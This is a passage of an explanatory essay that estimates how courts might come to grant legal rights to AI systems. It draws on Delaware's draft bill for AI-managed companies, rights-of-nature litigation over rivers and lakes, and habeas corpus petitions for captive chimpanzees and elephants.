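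The resignation is the weak point, because statutes commonly dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a set period, such as 90 days. Bayern reads the rule in a widely used model statute as a default that the operating agreement can override, and he also suggests that two LLCs could own each other. A judge might well reject this reading of a statute about business owners, and no court seems to have ruled on the question.

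Not all officials read existing law as generously as Bayern does. Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, said that an AI agent probably could not start an LLC there because of the "human touches" in the state's rules, according to Government Technology's *Delaware AI Commission Approves Creating Agentic AI Sandbox*. Bayern's method avoids this problem because a human founds the company and then leaves. Patibanda-Sanchez has since helped propose a type of company designed for AI agents.

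### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Delaware matters because more than two million businesses have their legal home there. In July 2026, Patibanda-Sanchez and John Nay, the founder of Norm Ai, described a new legal entity called the artificial intelligence company (AIC), in which an AI agent would manage daily business. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026), they argue that agents will trade whether or not the law is ready, and that a legal identity would give the agents' victims an entity to sue. They expect the activity to move offshore if no American state offers such a form.

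The details are in a draft bill dated 2 June, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026). An AIC could pursue any lawful purpose except banking, and could sue and be sued in its own name. The agent would run it "without routine human supervision or intervention". But the draft surrounds the agent with controls:

- **Membership:** Each AIC has exactly one member. During the trial, this must be a Delaware business entity and not an individual. The member can dissolve the AIC at any time, and an AIC that loses its member dissolves automatically, which closes Bayern's route.
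- **Capital:** The member must put in enough cash at the start and top it up when necessary. If the secretary of state set the minimum capital at $100,000 and an AIC owed $400,000, it would need more than $500,000 in assets, including at least $100,000 in cash or its equivalent.
- **Liability:** The member does not ordinarily pay the AIC's debts. It loses that shield if it uses the AIC for fraud or wilful lawbreaking, or lets it do business that the member knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose. Inadequate capital also exposes it.
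- **Time:** The trial lasts 30 months and each test at most 24. The whole Act expires 36 months after enactment unless legislators extend it.

The public descriptions make the agent sound more independent than the draft does. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that an AIC can sue "at the agent's direction", and the bill's main drafter told Spotlight Delaware, a local news site, that agents could file and defend lawsuits. Under the draft, however, only the member may sue in the AIC's name to enforce its rights, so an agent would have no way to sue its own member.

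A lawyer could still find a few useful phrases in the draft. It defines "person" to include an AI agent where the word refers to the manager, and the operating agreement binds the agent as well as the company. It also presumes that the agent intends the foreseeable consequences of its acts. Read literally, these provisions give an AI system duties. They are probably drafting conveniences, like Virginia's "rights" for delivery robots, because the agent gets no property and no remedy. The member may retrain the agent, and must swear before the trial begins that it can terminate the agent. An AIC would be a juristic person, but its AI manager would remain an object.

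Critics have focused on the liability shield. James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October 2026 requesting documents, and warned that his investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting such state projects. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) also reports that Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the shield looks too generous and lacks a developed justification. The corporate lawyer Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, asks why anyone would want to protect the owners of Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, and adds that another specialist, Ann Lipton, doubts the shield would work. Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre have also objected to machine-run companies.

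The plan's origins have also drawn complaints. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that the public case for it came from the official who would run the programme and the founder whose firm is helping to build it. The state also has a financial interest, since company taxes and fees bring in about a third of its revenue. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, notes that the draft would exempt many of the programme's records from the state's freedom of information law, which would make it hard for outsiders to judge the results.

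As of 19 November 2026, nobody had introduced the bill in the General Assembly, although the AI Commission was supposed to produce legislation by January 2026, according to Delaware News, the state's news service. A legislator on the responsible subcommittee told Spotlight Delaware that the Assembly would not consider the bill until 2027. It needs votes from three-fifths of the members of each house because it imposes a tax and fees. The governor has encouraged the project and the state would like the revenue, but passage in 2027 still looks less likely than not.

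### What this route would reach first

An ordinary lawsuit by or against an AIC would not count as stage 1, because the party would be the company, not the agent. But a supplier with an unpaid bill might name the agent itself to get around the member's liability shield. The member might also name the agent to shift the blame, as Air Canada seemed to do with its chatbot.

Guardians of chatbots have already reached stages 1 and 2, so the corporate route can't be the first to either, but it could well be the first to stage 3. Both sides in a commercial dispute usually have lawyers and something to lose, and under the draft bill, disputes over an AIC's transactions would go to Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in business cases. If the bill became law in June 2027, the trial programme would start by December and the first AICs could be trading in early 2028. A contested claim about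 an agent's own duties might follow between 2028 and 2030, and an appeal a year or two later. If the bill fails, the corporate route would have to wait for another legislature to try something similar, which could take many years. Some states are instead passing exclusion statutes.

An AIC might also raise a constitutional question early, because it would start with the rights companies have already won. Suppose an agent running an AIC buys an advertisement against a candidate for governor, and a state fines the AIC under a law against political spending by machines. Nobody at the member company chose the words or knew about them. The AIC's lawyers would cite *Bellotti* and argue that voters are entitled to hear the message. The state would cite the passages in *Citizens United* about associations of citizens, and ask which citizens were speaking. A court would then have to decide whether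 a company's rights depend on humans taking part in what it does. Even if the AIC won, the right would belong to the company and not to the agent running it.

Stage 5 is much further off on this route. A court could recognise an agent's own capacity to hold property if a legislature first granted that capacity, which the Delaware draft does not do. If the trial went well, a later statute might grant it in the 2030s for practical reasons, such as letting agents hold money to pay damages. A court could then reach stage 5 in the first dispute over that money, without anyone having to show that the agent was conscious. The agent's owner would probably still be free to switch it off.

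## What do the cases on rivers and ecosystems predict?

People who sue on behalf of a river usually want to stop someone from damaging it, so their cases are closer than the Southern Pacific's tax cases to a suit to stop the deletion of an AI model. The idea that nature can have rights is more than fifty years old. Whole Community News' *CELDF releases 1st 'State of Rights of Nature Report'* (2026) counts over 35 countries that recognise rights of nature in some way, along with over 60 local governments and tribal nations in the United States. American state and federal courts have been much less receptive.

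### Stone's article and Douglas's dissent

Christopher Stone's *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972) proposed giving legal rights to forests, oceans, rivers and the environment as a whole. Stone added in a footnote that readers could also apply the analysis to "humanoids, computers, and so forth". He pointed out that earlier extensions of rights, to children, women and companies among others, had also seemed unthinkable beforehand.

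Stone argued that a thing has rights only if it can bring a legal action itself, the court has to take injury to it into account, and the remedy benefits it. He imagined a factory that does $10,000 of damage a year to a stream but only $3,000 of damage to the landowners downstream. If the landowners win, the factory pays them $3,000 and nobody has to restock the stream with fish. If cleaning up would cost more than $3,000, the factory may keep paying and polluting. Rebecca Trinidad's suit against OpenAI was similar, because winning would have brought her money but done nothing for the persona she said the company had disabled.

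Stone proposed letting a friend of an endangered river ask a court to become its guardian. The guardian could inspect the river, sue in its name and speak for it when officials set pollution limits. If the guardian lost, the judgment would bind the river, so the same activists could not regroup under another name and sue again. Stone answered the objection that nobody can know what a river needs by saying that he could tell when his lawn needed water with more certainty than the Attorney General could tell what the United States needed.

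In *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972), the Sierra Club challenged a $35 million Disney ski resort planned for Mineral King, a valley in California. The U.S. Supreme Court's majority held that the club's longtime interest in conservation did not give it standing, because it had not alleged that its members used the valley. Justice William O. Douglas dissented. He thought the case should have been called *Mineral King v. Morton*, since ships and corporations already appear in court as parties, and he wanted people who knew the valley well to speak for it.

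Douglas's dissent became famous, but the club did better by following the majority. According to High Country News, it amended its complaint to describe the harm to its members, and the resort was stopped. Environmental groups could now get into court by finding a member who hiked in the affected area, which is probably why few of them tested Douglas's theory. If chatbot users start to win lawsuits as customers, there will also be less pressure to claim personhood for AI systems.

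### From the idea to the first rulings

On 19 September 2006, 34 years after Stone's article, the borough of Tamaqua, Pennsylvania, passed what campaigners regard as the first rights of nature law in the Western legal system. Residents were trying to keep sewage sludge and other waste out of an old mining pit. The ordinance treated "natural communities, and ecosystems" as persons for the enforcement of civil rights.

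In 2008, Ecuador's voters approved a constitution that gives nature a right to exist and regenerate, and lets anyone ask the authorities to enforce it. The first important ruling came three years later, in 2011, when a provincial court ordered a halt to dumping road-building debris in the Vilcabamba River and told the government to plan a clean-up. Earth Law Center's *Pacha Mama vs the State* recounts that the local government largely ignored the order. In 2021, thirteen years after the vote, Ecuador's highest court, the Constitutional Court, gave the new rights much more force when it ruled against mining in the Los Cedros forest.

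In 2016, Colombia's Constitutional Court declared the Atrato River a subject of rights, although no legal text expressly gave rivers rights. Illegal mining had polluted the river, and the court ordered the government to clean it up. It also made the government and the communities along the river joint guardians of the Atrato.

New Zealand's Whanganui River gained legal personhood through negotiation. *‘Rights of Nature’ and Colorado’s Climate Solutions* (Wockner, 2026) describes a 140-year legal battle by Māori to protect the river and have the state recognise their view of it as alive. They reached an agreement with the government in 2012, and Parliament made the river a legal person in 2017. Two guardians act for it, one chosen by the river's Māori tribes and the other by the government.

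Spain's parliament granted legal personality to the Mar Menor, a polluted coastal lagoon, in September 2022, after a citizens' initiative. More than fifty deputies of the right-wing party Vox challenged the law, but Spain's Constitutional Court upheld it in November 2024, with a dissent (Tribunal Constitucional (2024), *Sentencia 142/2024*). The court described the law as a move from human-centred protection to "moderate ecocentrism". The decree setting up the lagoon's guardianship quotes that passage (BOE (2025), Spain's official gazette). The guardianship has three bodies, one of them scientific, and anyone may also sue in the lagoon's name. Lozano Cutanda (2025), in *La personificación jurídica del Mar Menor*, argues that the law remains uncertain even after the judgment and the decree.

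The lagoon has since appeared in a criminal case against two companies accused of discharging more than 162,000 cubic metres of nitrate-contaminated wastewater. Greenpeace and other groups represented it, according to the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor, a database of such cases, and the claim for damages came to €506,137. The claim concerns damage to the lagoon rather than its neighbours' losses, which is the kind of claim Stone's stream lacked.

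Latin American courts have produced most of the recent rulings. On 29 May 2025 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights issued an advisory opinion on the climate emergency that endorsed rights of nature. Native News Online calls it the most significant ruling on the subject in international law, and *Rethinking Nature's Rights* (Bustos 2026) notes that many people saw it as a vindication. An advisory opinion does not itself settle a dispute, but one court has already relied on this one to ban mining in a páramo, a high Andean moorland (Sharing4Good). In Ecuador such claims are becoming routine. A local judge ruled for the Portoviejo River in February 2026 (Eco Jurisprudence Monitor, *Santa Ana (Ecuador) Court Case*), and in August another court found that mining in the Ortega River basin had violated nature's rights (Eco Jurisprudence Monitor, *Court Case*).

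### The claims that failed

In March 2017 the High Court of the Indian state of Uttarakhand declared the Ganges and the Yamuna legal persons and named state officials as their guardians. The state government objected to this role and asked, among other things, who would have to pay if a river flooded and drowned someone. India's Supreme Court suspended the ruling that July.

The Colorado River's case ended even sooner. On 25 September 2017, the lawyer Jason Flores-Williams sued the state of Colorado in the name of the Colorado River Ecosystem, with the environmental group Deep Green Resistance and several individuals as next friends. Aspen Journalism's *Colorado river personhood case pulled by proponents* reports that the state asked the court to dismiss the case and, on 16 November, warned Flores-Williams that it would seek sanctions unless he withdrew. Federal courts can punish lawyers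 for frivolous arguments with anything from a reprimand to disbarment. He gave up the case on 3 December, and the judge dismissed it with prejudice the next day. In the terms used for AI claims, the river reached stage 1 but not stage 2, because no judge answered its claim.

The threat of sanctions against lawyers may help explain why Seth Brunell had no lawyer in Vermont. People who represent themselves can also be sanctioned, but they have no licence to lose. Careful lawyers have reason to wait for a stronger case, so the first filings for AI systems will tend to be the weakest.

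In February 2019, about 60% of those voting in Toledo, Ohio, approved a Lake Erie Bill of Rights. Pollution in the lake had left the city without drinkable water for nearly three days in 2014. The law gave the lake and its watershed a right to "exist, flourish, and naturally evolve", which any resident could enforce. A farming business that spread fertiliser in the watershed sued the city the day after the vote, and the state of Ohio later joined the business in the suit.

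Judge Jack Zouhary of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio struck down the whole measure a year later in *Order Invalidating Lake Erie Bill of Rights* (2020). He found the rights unconstitutionally vague because nobody could tell whether catching fish or pulling up weeds would violate them. He also held that Toledo had no power to override state law for a lake that borders four states and two countries. He wrote, "This is not a close call," but thought the city could probably pass a carefully drafted law against water pollution. The lake never became a plaintiff. People who expected to be sued under the measure challenged it first, as AI developers surely would if a city gave rights to their models.

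### How Ohio and Florida banned the suits

Before Zouhary ruled, Ohio's legislature used the state budget to ban suits by nature. The ban took effect eight months after the Toledo vote (Ohio Revised Code's *Standing of Nature or Ecosystem* (2022)). It denies nature and ecosystems standing in Ohio's main trial courts and bars anyone from suing there on their behalf. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association took some of the credit and called the measure a big win for businesses with permits.

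Florida banned legal rights for bodies of water before voters in one county could approve them. In June 2020 a commission in Orange County, which includes Orlando, put a charter amendment on the November ballot that would give local waters the right to exist and flow. According to Inside Climate News' *Two Lakes, Two Streams and a Marsh Filed a Lawsuit in Florida*, a state legislator with the support of the Florida Farm Bureau slipped the ban into a 111-page bill, which the governor signed in July. A paper by analysts at the state's House of Representatives, available on the Florida Senate's website, had justified the ban by noting that dissenting opinions in the Supreme Court were inspiring "lengthy yet unsuccessful litigation". In November, 89% of the county's voters approved the amendment despite the ban.

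The next year two lakes, two streams and a marsh sued to stop a developer from filling in wetlands. A trial judge dismissed the case in July 2022, and Florida's Sixth District Court of Appeal ruled against the waters in *Wilde Cypress Branch v. Hamilton* (2024). The waters were named parties throughout, and lawyers argued both sides. But in its three-page opinion, the appeals court explained only that state law overrides a county charter, so it did not have to consider whether a stream can hold rights.

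The Florida and Ohio bans don't apply to AI. The Florida Statutes' *Environmental Protection Act* (2025) bars rights for plants, animals, bodies of water and other parts of the natural environment, and the Ohio Revised Code's *Standing of nature or ecosystem* excludes "human creations" from its definition of nature. Utah's later law covers both nature and AI. The Florida and Ohio bans still matter as a precedent for legislators because they show how easily an industry can block a new kind of plaintiff, sometimes before the first suit is filed.

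### Why some claims succeeded

| Ecosystem | Legal basis | Who could act for it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vilcabamba River, 2011 | National constitution | Anyone | Won, but officials largely ignored the order |
| Atrato River, 2016 | The court's reading of the constitution | Government and local communities | Won |
| Whanganui River, 2017 | National statute | Two appointed guardians | Parliament granted personhood |
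| Ganges and Yamuna, 2017 | The court's own reasoning | State officials | Supreme Court suspended the ruling |
| Colorado River, 2017 | None | Self-appointed next friends | Withdrawn |
| Lake Erie, 2019–20 | City charter | The city or any resident | Struck down |
| Orange County waters, 2021–24 | County charter | Local citizens | State law overrode the charter |
| Mar Menor, 2022–24 | National statute | Anyone, and a three-part guardianship | Upheld |

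A constitution or national statute seems to matter most. Both American local laws failed because a higher level of government had final authority. The main exception is the Atrato, where the judges could build on the constitutional rights of the people who lived by the river. Inside Climate News found in 2022 that no American court outside a tribal jurisdiction had ever upheld a local law of this kind, and the Florida appeal has since ended in another defeat. Even so, the Rappahannock Tribe is arguing that its river has rights, in a challenge to a Virginia permit to take up to nine million gallons a day from it (Trilling, 2026, *Is “rights of nature” the right phrase?*).

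Named guardians matter more for enforcing a ruling than for winning one, since Ecuador and Spain let anyone sue. Someone has to check that the polluter obeys, and nobody did that effectively for the Vilcabamba River. Guardians also have to be willing to serve, as the Uttarakhand case showed.

Unlike a lone activist, a people with an old grievance can have the patience to negotiate for decades and a recognised relationship with the river, as Māori did. But a grievance mainly helps to get a good law passed, and it won't make a bad law hold up in court. Toledo's residents lost even though they had gone without drinking water.

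### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Claims for AI systems currently have none of these advantages. No national law supports them, their would-be guardians appoint themselves, and the users of companion chatbots are scattered, with grievances that are at most a few years old. Protecting a river also benefits the people who drink from it and fish in it, while preserving an old AI model would usually benefit far fewer people.

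Ownership is a more lasting difference. No company designed the Whanganui River, and the government transferred its share of the riverbed to the new legal person as part of the settlement. Pollution rules cost factory owners money but let them keep their factories. A model's right not to be deleted would oblige the developer to preserve its own product for the product's sake, and an American developer would argue that the state had taken its property without compensation. That argument is stronger against a duty to keep a model running than against a duty to store a copy, which costs little.

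Courts sometimes put nature ahead of an owner's rights. Ecuador's Constitutional Court has held that the state may temporarily limit private property rights to restore a contaminated site, according to the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor. Stone suggested that courts might intervene for natural objects on private land under roughly the same conditions that let them take charge of a neglected or mistreated child. A lawyer for an AI system could similarly compare the developer to an unfit parent, though an American judge would probably need a statute before accepting the comparison.

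Rivers also make no statements about themselves, whereas a chatbot can plead not to be deleted. Chat logs are nevertheless worse evidence of a model's needs than brown grass is of a lawn's, because a developer can train a model to express contentment and a user can coax it into expressing dread, while a dry lawn turns brown whatever its owner wants. Courts would also have to decide what to do when an AI system disagrees with its guardian during a hearing, a problem that has never come up with rivers.

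Some of the difficulties in the river cases also arise for AI systems. Stone admitted that a court might have to choose between a stream, the river it feeds and the whole water cycle. Ehrett similarly asks whether the legal person would be a chatbot or the model behind it. Zouhary's objection to vagueness would apply even more strongly to a model's right to "exist", since developers constantly update their models and nobody could say which update ended the old one. Smith (2026), in *Rights of Nature*, warns that rights for nature could subject routine development, such as mines and building projects, to endless litigation. Software companies would make the same complaint about rights for AI.

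The timing is harder to apply to AI. The Tamaqua ordinance came 34 years after Stone's article. The same delay after Solum's 1992 article on AI personhood would put the first statute in about 2026, but no legislature is close to passing one. The interval between a law and its first case is a more useful guide. It was three years in Ecuador, about six months in Orange County and one day in Toledo. If an American city gave rights to AI systems in 2030, the law could be in court within months, and an appeals court might rule by 2034. Judging by the American cases so far, that ruling would probably concern the powers of cities.

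## What do the animal cases predict?

Claims for captive animals resemble claims for AI systems more closely than the river cases do. Each animal claim concerns an individual that somebody owns, and the argument depends on what that individual's mind is like. The Nonhuman Rights Project, founded by the lawyer Steven Wise, has brought most of the important animal cases. Since December 2013 it has asked judges in several US states to free chimpanzees and elephants, and it has not yet won.

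### How the Nonhuman Rights Project builds a case

In *Rattling the Cage* (2000), Wise argued that American judges should extend the common law's protection of liberty to any being with enough autonomy, starting with chimpanzees and bonobos. Judges make the common law and can change it. Wise chose habeas corpus because of its history. In 1772 an English court used the writ to free James Somerset, an enslaved man held on a ship in London. Law & Crime quotes Wise's group as believing that the writ turned enslaved people "from a legal thing to a legal person".

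The group first chooses a state, preferring one where judges rather than legislators decide the scope of habeas corpus and where an outsider may petition for a prisoner. New York met both conditions. Michigan's rules on outsiders are especially generous, and an appeals court there agreed that the group could petition on someone else's behalf. The group still lost, because the court did not accept that a chimpanzee was a person.

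The group next chooses a species. Field researchers have studied chimpanzees and elephants for decades, so many experts can testify about them. The group also tends to pick individual animals kept in bleak surroundings. *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Honorable Eugene M. Fahey* (2026), written by a retired New York judge, describes two such chimpanzees. Tommy lived in a small cage on a used trailer lot, and Kiko lived in a cement storefront in Niagara Falls. The petitions argued that confining a chimpanzee at all was unlawful. They did not allege cruelty or ask for better conditions, because a court might then have ordered only a larger cage.

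The scientific evidence in these cases comes from affidavits, or sworn written statements. In the Colorado case, seven biologists described elephants' self-awareness, empathy, and use of up to 47 types of call and more than 300 gestures and signals. Such experts usually describe the species rather than the animal in the case. When the Nonhuman Rights Project sued over Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo, its experts did not discuss her care, while the zoo's chief veterinarian swore that she was healthy and that moving her could endanger her.

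Finally, the group files again when it loses. Traditionally, a prisoner who fails before one judge may apply to another, and the group used this rule to bring second petitions with more evidence. But a New York appeals court complained in 2017 that nothing had changed since the first petitions, and in Michigan a denial may be final unless a higher court reverses it.

### The New York cases

In the first week of December 2013, the Nonhuman Rights Project filed three petitions on behalf of chimpanzees, one for Tommy, one for Kiko, and one for Hercules and Leo, who were used in research at Stony Brook University. All three trial judges denied the petitions. An appeals court rejected Tommy's case in December 2014, holding that chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties. A month later, another appeals court rejected Kiko's case, holding that habeas corpus gives a prisoner release and the group wanted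 only to move him to a sanctuary.

The second petition for Hercules and Leo got further. In April 2015, Justice Jaffe, who described legal status as "all-or-nothing", ordered the university to justify holding them, and in May she heard both sides. She ruled for the university because the decision in Tommy's case bound her, but added that chimpanzees might some day win rights. Hercules and Leo reached a sanctuary in 2018, so a lawsuit may put pressure on an owner even when it fails.

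In May 2018, New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, refused to hear the second petitions for Tommy and Kiko. Fahey, then one of its judges, agreed with the refusal but wrote that a chimpanzee, even if it is not a person, is certainly not a mere thing. He now argues that habeas corpus should depend on a being's intrinsic nature, particularly its autonomy, and that elephants deserve at least a hearing on the merits.

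This time the Court of Appeals heard full argument, in the case of an elephant named Happy. It ruled against her by five votes to two in June 2022. In *In the Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Breheny*, Chief Judge Janet DiFiore wrote that the writ of habeas corpus protects human beings "because they are humans", whatever an elephant's intelligence. She reasoned that moving Happy to a sanctuary would not be release, and that a ruling for Happy would have an "enormous destabilizing impact on modern society" because farmers, laboratories and pet owners would have to defend themselves against similar petitions. She directed the Nonhuman Rights Project to the legislature.

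Judge Rowan Wilson replied in dissent that "this has never been done before" is "an argument against all progress". Judges had used the writ to free enslaved people at a time when the law treated them as property. He would have let a court weigh the harm of confinement to Happy against its value to the zoo and to society. DiFiore objected that a court applying this test would decide whether an elephant would be better off elsewhere, when it should decide whether anyone is holding her illegally.

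Verdict's *New York's High Court Rejects a Habeas Corpus Petition* (2022) suggested that the two dissents might mark a turning point, because arguments for animal rights no longer looked "off the wall". Wilson has since become New York's chief judge. But the majority opinion binds every lower court in the state, and the three later cases with appellate rulings, all from other states, have so far had the same outcome.

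### Colorado, Michigan and Hawaii

The Colorado case concerned five elderly elephants at the Cheyenne Mountain Zoo. The trial judge had to assume at that stage that the group's factual claims were true. He accepted that the elephants would be better off in a sanctuary, but he dismissed the petition. He also found that the group could not act as the elephants' next friend because it had not shown it was better placed than the zoo to speak for them.

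In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025), the Colorado Supreme Court voted 6–0 to uphold the dismissal of a habeas petition for zoo elephants. Colorado's habeas statute covers any "person", and the court reasoned that legislators would have mentioned animals if they had meant to include them. It also declined to base habeas relief on a test of autonomy. At the hearing, Justice Melissa Hart had asked whether people's pets might be next: "How do I know when it stops?" (ABC News' *Can an elephant sue to leave a zoo?*).

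In Michigan, the group petitioned on behalf of seven chimpanzees at a roadside zoo. The courts never required the zoo to respond, according to Duane Morris' *Nonhuman Rights Project Loses Another “Personhood” Case*, so the case reached the equivalent of stage 4 without passing through stage 3. Judge Matthew Ackerman's opinion for the state's Court of Appeals, *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC* (2025), started from the rule, stated by the eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone, that animals are property. Ackerman held that only the state's Supreme Court could change that rule. He also saw no natural stopping point for an exception based on intelligence, since even a dog can tell whether someone kicked it or tripped over it.

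On 17 July 2026 the Michigan Supreme Court declined to hear *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC*. Justice Elizabeth Welch, the only one of the seven justices to dissent, doubted that Blackstone's reading of Genesis was a sound basis for modern law. She also retold the story of Bruno, a caged chimpanzee who had learned sign language and who signed "KEY OUT" when a researcher asked for his name.

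A loss in one state makes the next case harder. Hawaii's appeals judges relied on the Michigan decision, and a brief in a dispute over the Pittsburgh Zoo's elephants cited it too, according to the Nonhuman Rights Project's *Plaintiff-Appellant's Motion for Reconsideration* (2026). A careless early suit for an AI system could likewise make later AI cases harder if an appeals court rejected it in a broad published opinion.

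The newest case concerns Mari and Vaigai, two elephants at the Honolulu Zoo. The Hawaiʻi Intermediate Court of Appeals (2026) held that elephants are not persons, that the state's habeas statute had replaced the common law writ, and that that writ covered only persons anyway. The state's Supreme Court took the case in June and heard argument in November, as Ladao reported in *The Hawaiʻi Supreme Court to decide on the rights of elephants* (2026). The court seems not to have ruled by early December.

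According to the Hawaiʻi State Judiciary, the justices must decide whether the statute replaced the common law writ and, if it did not, whether that writ extends to animals. They could therefore rule against the elephants on the first question without reaching the second. A win looks unlikely given how similar cases have gone elsewhere, but the court chose to hear the case, and a win would give lawyers for AI systems their best precedent so far.

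### Must a holder of rights be able to bear duties?

The judges in Tommy's case wrote in 2014 that chimpanzees "cannot bear any legal duties" or answer for their actions, so giving them legal rights would be inappropriate. Courts in Connecticut, New York and Michigan later repeated the argument. It rests on the idea of a social contract, in which people give up some of their natural freedom in return for society's protection. On this view, animals cannot claim the protection because they cannot make that bargain. Ackerman quoted the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought it impossible to make covenants with beasts because they do not understand our speech.

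This view rested partly on a misquotation. *Black's Law Dictionary*, which the 2014 judges cited, quoted the jurist John Salmond as defining a person as a being capable of "rights and duties", when he had written "rights or duties". The group found the error in 2017 and the dictionary's editor agreed to correct it, but the argument remained in use.

Infants would fail this test, but Fahey pointed out in 2018 that nobody would think it improper to seek habeas corpus for an infant or for a parent with dementia. DiFiore answered that humans as a species can accept duties, whereas animals can do so neither "individually nor collectively". Wilson replied that, under social contract theory, some members of a species cannot enter the contract for the others. A baby would have to be a party to the contract to get rights from it.

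Wilson also thought the majority had confused granting rights with holding them. A landowner's right to keep strangers off her land puts a duty on the strangers. Likewise, the law against capturing bald eagles puts a duty on people and none on the eagles. Welch drew on a brief by the philosophers Gary Comstock and Peter Singer and their colleague Adam Lerner, who argued that no classical social contract theorist had derived basic rights from the ability to bear duties. John Locke, for example, believed that people had natural rights before there was any government.

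The dissenters have the stronger argument. The appeal to species defends the duties test only by adding a second rule, that rights belong to human beings, and that rule would be enough on its own. DiFiore and the Colorado justices adopted it openly. The duties argument therefore probably doesn't decide these cases, and a claimant who could meet the duties test might still lose.

### Suits under statutes

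Other advocates have looked for a statute that lets an animal sue. In *Cetacean Community v. Bush* (2004), a lawyer sued the government in the name of the world's whales, porpoises and dolphins to challenge the Navy's use of loud sonar. The Ninth Circuit saw nothing in the Constitution that prevents Congress from letting animals sue, but it found that Congress had not done so in the environmental laws at issue. The court wrote that if Congress had wanted to take such an extraordinary step, it should have "said so plainly."

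That precedent also decided the case of Naruto, the macaque in the copyright dispute. The campaign group PETA had sued as his next friend. While the appeal was pending, it settled with the photographer and asked the court to drop the case. The judges refused and accused PETA of using the monkey as a pawn. Their complaint applies equally to an organisation that sues for an AI system, since the organisation may have goals, such as publicity or a broad precedent, that do nothing for the system.

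PETA has since asserted a right of its own. It sued two federal health institutes for a live video feed from laboratories that keep rhesus macaques, arguing that the First Amendment gave it a right to hear the monkeys. A federal judge in Maryland dismissed the suit on 13 February 2026, as Simpson explains in *PETA's Monkey Speech Claim Fails*. The judge found no authority for treating the macaques' sounds as protected speech, and called PETA's theory "boundless" because it would let anyone interested in animal sounds go to court.

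A user who claimed a right to keep hearing from a chatbot could more easily meet the first point, because a chatbot produces sentences that people can read. The second point would be just as hard to meet, since millions of users could sue over a single update. Even a user who met both would have no First Amendment claim against a private company.

### Wins in other countries

Courts elsewhere have been more generous. In 2015 a judge in Buenos Aires recognised an orangutan named Sandra as a non-human person, and she moved to a sanctuary in Florida in 2019. In 2016 another Argentine judge granted habeas corpus to Cecilia, a chimpanzee living alone in the Mendoza zoo, and sent her to a sanctuary in Brazil. The Islamabad High Court ruled in May 2020 that Kaavan, an elephant, should leave the city's zoo, and he flew to Cambodia that November.

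The case of Estrellita, a woolly monkey in Ecuador, most resembles a dispute over a chatbot. A librarian had kept her at home for 18 years when the authorities seized her in 2019 and put her in a zoo. The librarian filed for habeas corpus to get her back, but Estrellita had already died. Ecuador's Constitutional Court took up the case anyway and held in 2022 that the constitution's rights of nature extend to individual animals.

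The court found that seizing Estrellita from the librarian had violated her rights, but so had taking her from the forest and keeping her as a pet. A judge who took an AI system's interests seriously might conclude that its devoted user had harmed it, for example by coaxing it into expressing distress. The ruling also shows that a court can decide a case after its subject is gone, if its rules allow this.

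Advocates like to cite these four cases, but others failed. Austrian courts refused to appoint a guardian for a chimpanzee named Hiasl, and higher courts in Colombia overturned a habeas ruling for a bear. The animals that won had advantages that an AI system would lack. Ecuador's constitution already gave rights to nature. Sandra, Cecilia and Kaavan lived in zoos under public control, and each had a sanctuary willing to take them, so no private company lost a valuable product.

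### The record so far

| Milestone in the American campaign | Date | Years since the theory | Years since the first petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise publishes *Rattling the Cage* | 2000 | 0 | – |
| First petition (Tommy) | December 2013 | 13 | 0 |
| First appellate decision (Tommy) | December 2014 | 14 | 1 |
| First hearing with both sides (Hercules and Leo) | May 2015 | 15 | 1½ |
| First decision by a state's highest court after full argument (Happy) | June 2022 | 22 | 8½ |
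| First win | None yet | – | – |

The length of the first interval depends heavily on the starting point. It would be 41 years if counted from Stone's 1972 article, and Wise had been practising animal law for years before his book appeared. The intervals after the first petition are more certain because courts record the dates.

Individual cases have moved faster than the campaign as a whole. Happy's case took about three years and eight months from petition to final decision. The Colorado zoo complained of 19 months of litigation, according to Colorado Politics (2025), but habeas appeals there skip the intermediate appeals court. Davis dates the Hawaii petition to October 2023 in *Our Case for Elephant Rights in Hawai‘i Continues*, so the elephants waited just over three years for their hearing in the state's highest court.

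| Type of claim | Won | Lost | Still on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonhuman Rights Project petitions, by state | None | New York, Connecticut, California, Colorado, Michigan | Hawaii, Pennsylvania |
| Animals as plaintiffs under federal statutes | None | The cetaceans, Naruto | – |
| Well-known foreign cases | Sandra, Cecilia, Kaavan, Estrellita | Hiasl, the Colombian bear | – |

The American losses are a bad sign for AI systems. The group had experienced lawyers, sympathetic clients and science that the courts hardly questioned, but it persuaded only two judges in New York and one in Michigan to dissent. To grant an AI system rights through the common law, a judge would have to go further on weaker evidence. The losses are not fully independent, however, because each court cited the ones before it. The Michigan loss also may not be quite final, since the group asked the state's Supreme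 Court in August 2026 to reconsider.

### The same arguments against an AI system

The duties argument would weaken first. A software agent can follow rules and carry out a contract, and Hobbes's objection that beasts do not understand speech hardly fits a chatbot. But DiFiore's version of the test also requires that the claimant can "be held legally accountable", and AI systems cannot pay damages unless a legislature lets them hold money. If one did, lawyers for AI systems could invoke the test that lawyers for animals have spent a decade attacking. Most judges would probably respond by relying on the simpler rule that these rights belong to human beings.

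The rule that only human beings can seek habeas corpus excludes AI systems as well as elephants, and becoming a juristic person would not help. DiFiore noted that companies cannot use habeas corpus because nobody can hold a company in custody. Colorado's general definition of "person" includes companies, but the justices still limited the habeas statute to human beings. An AI system with the legal status of a company could perhaps sue over an unpaid bill, but it could not use habeas corpus to challenge its confinement.

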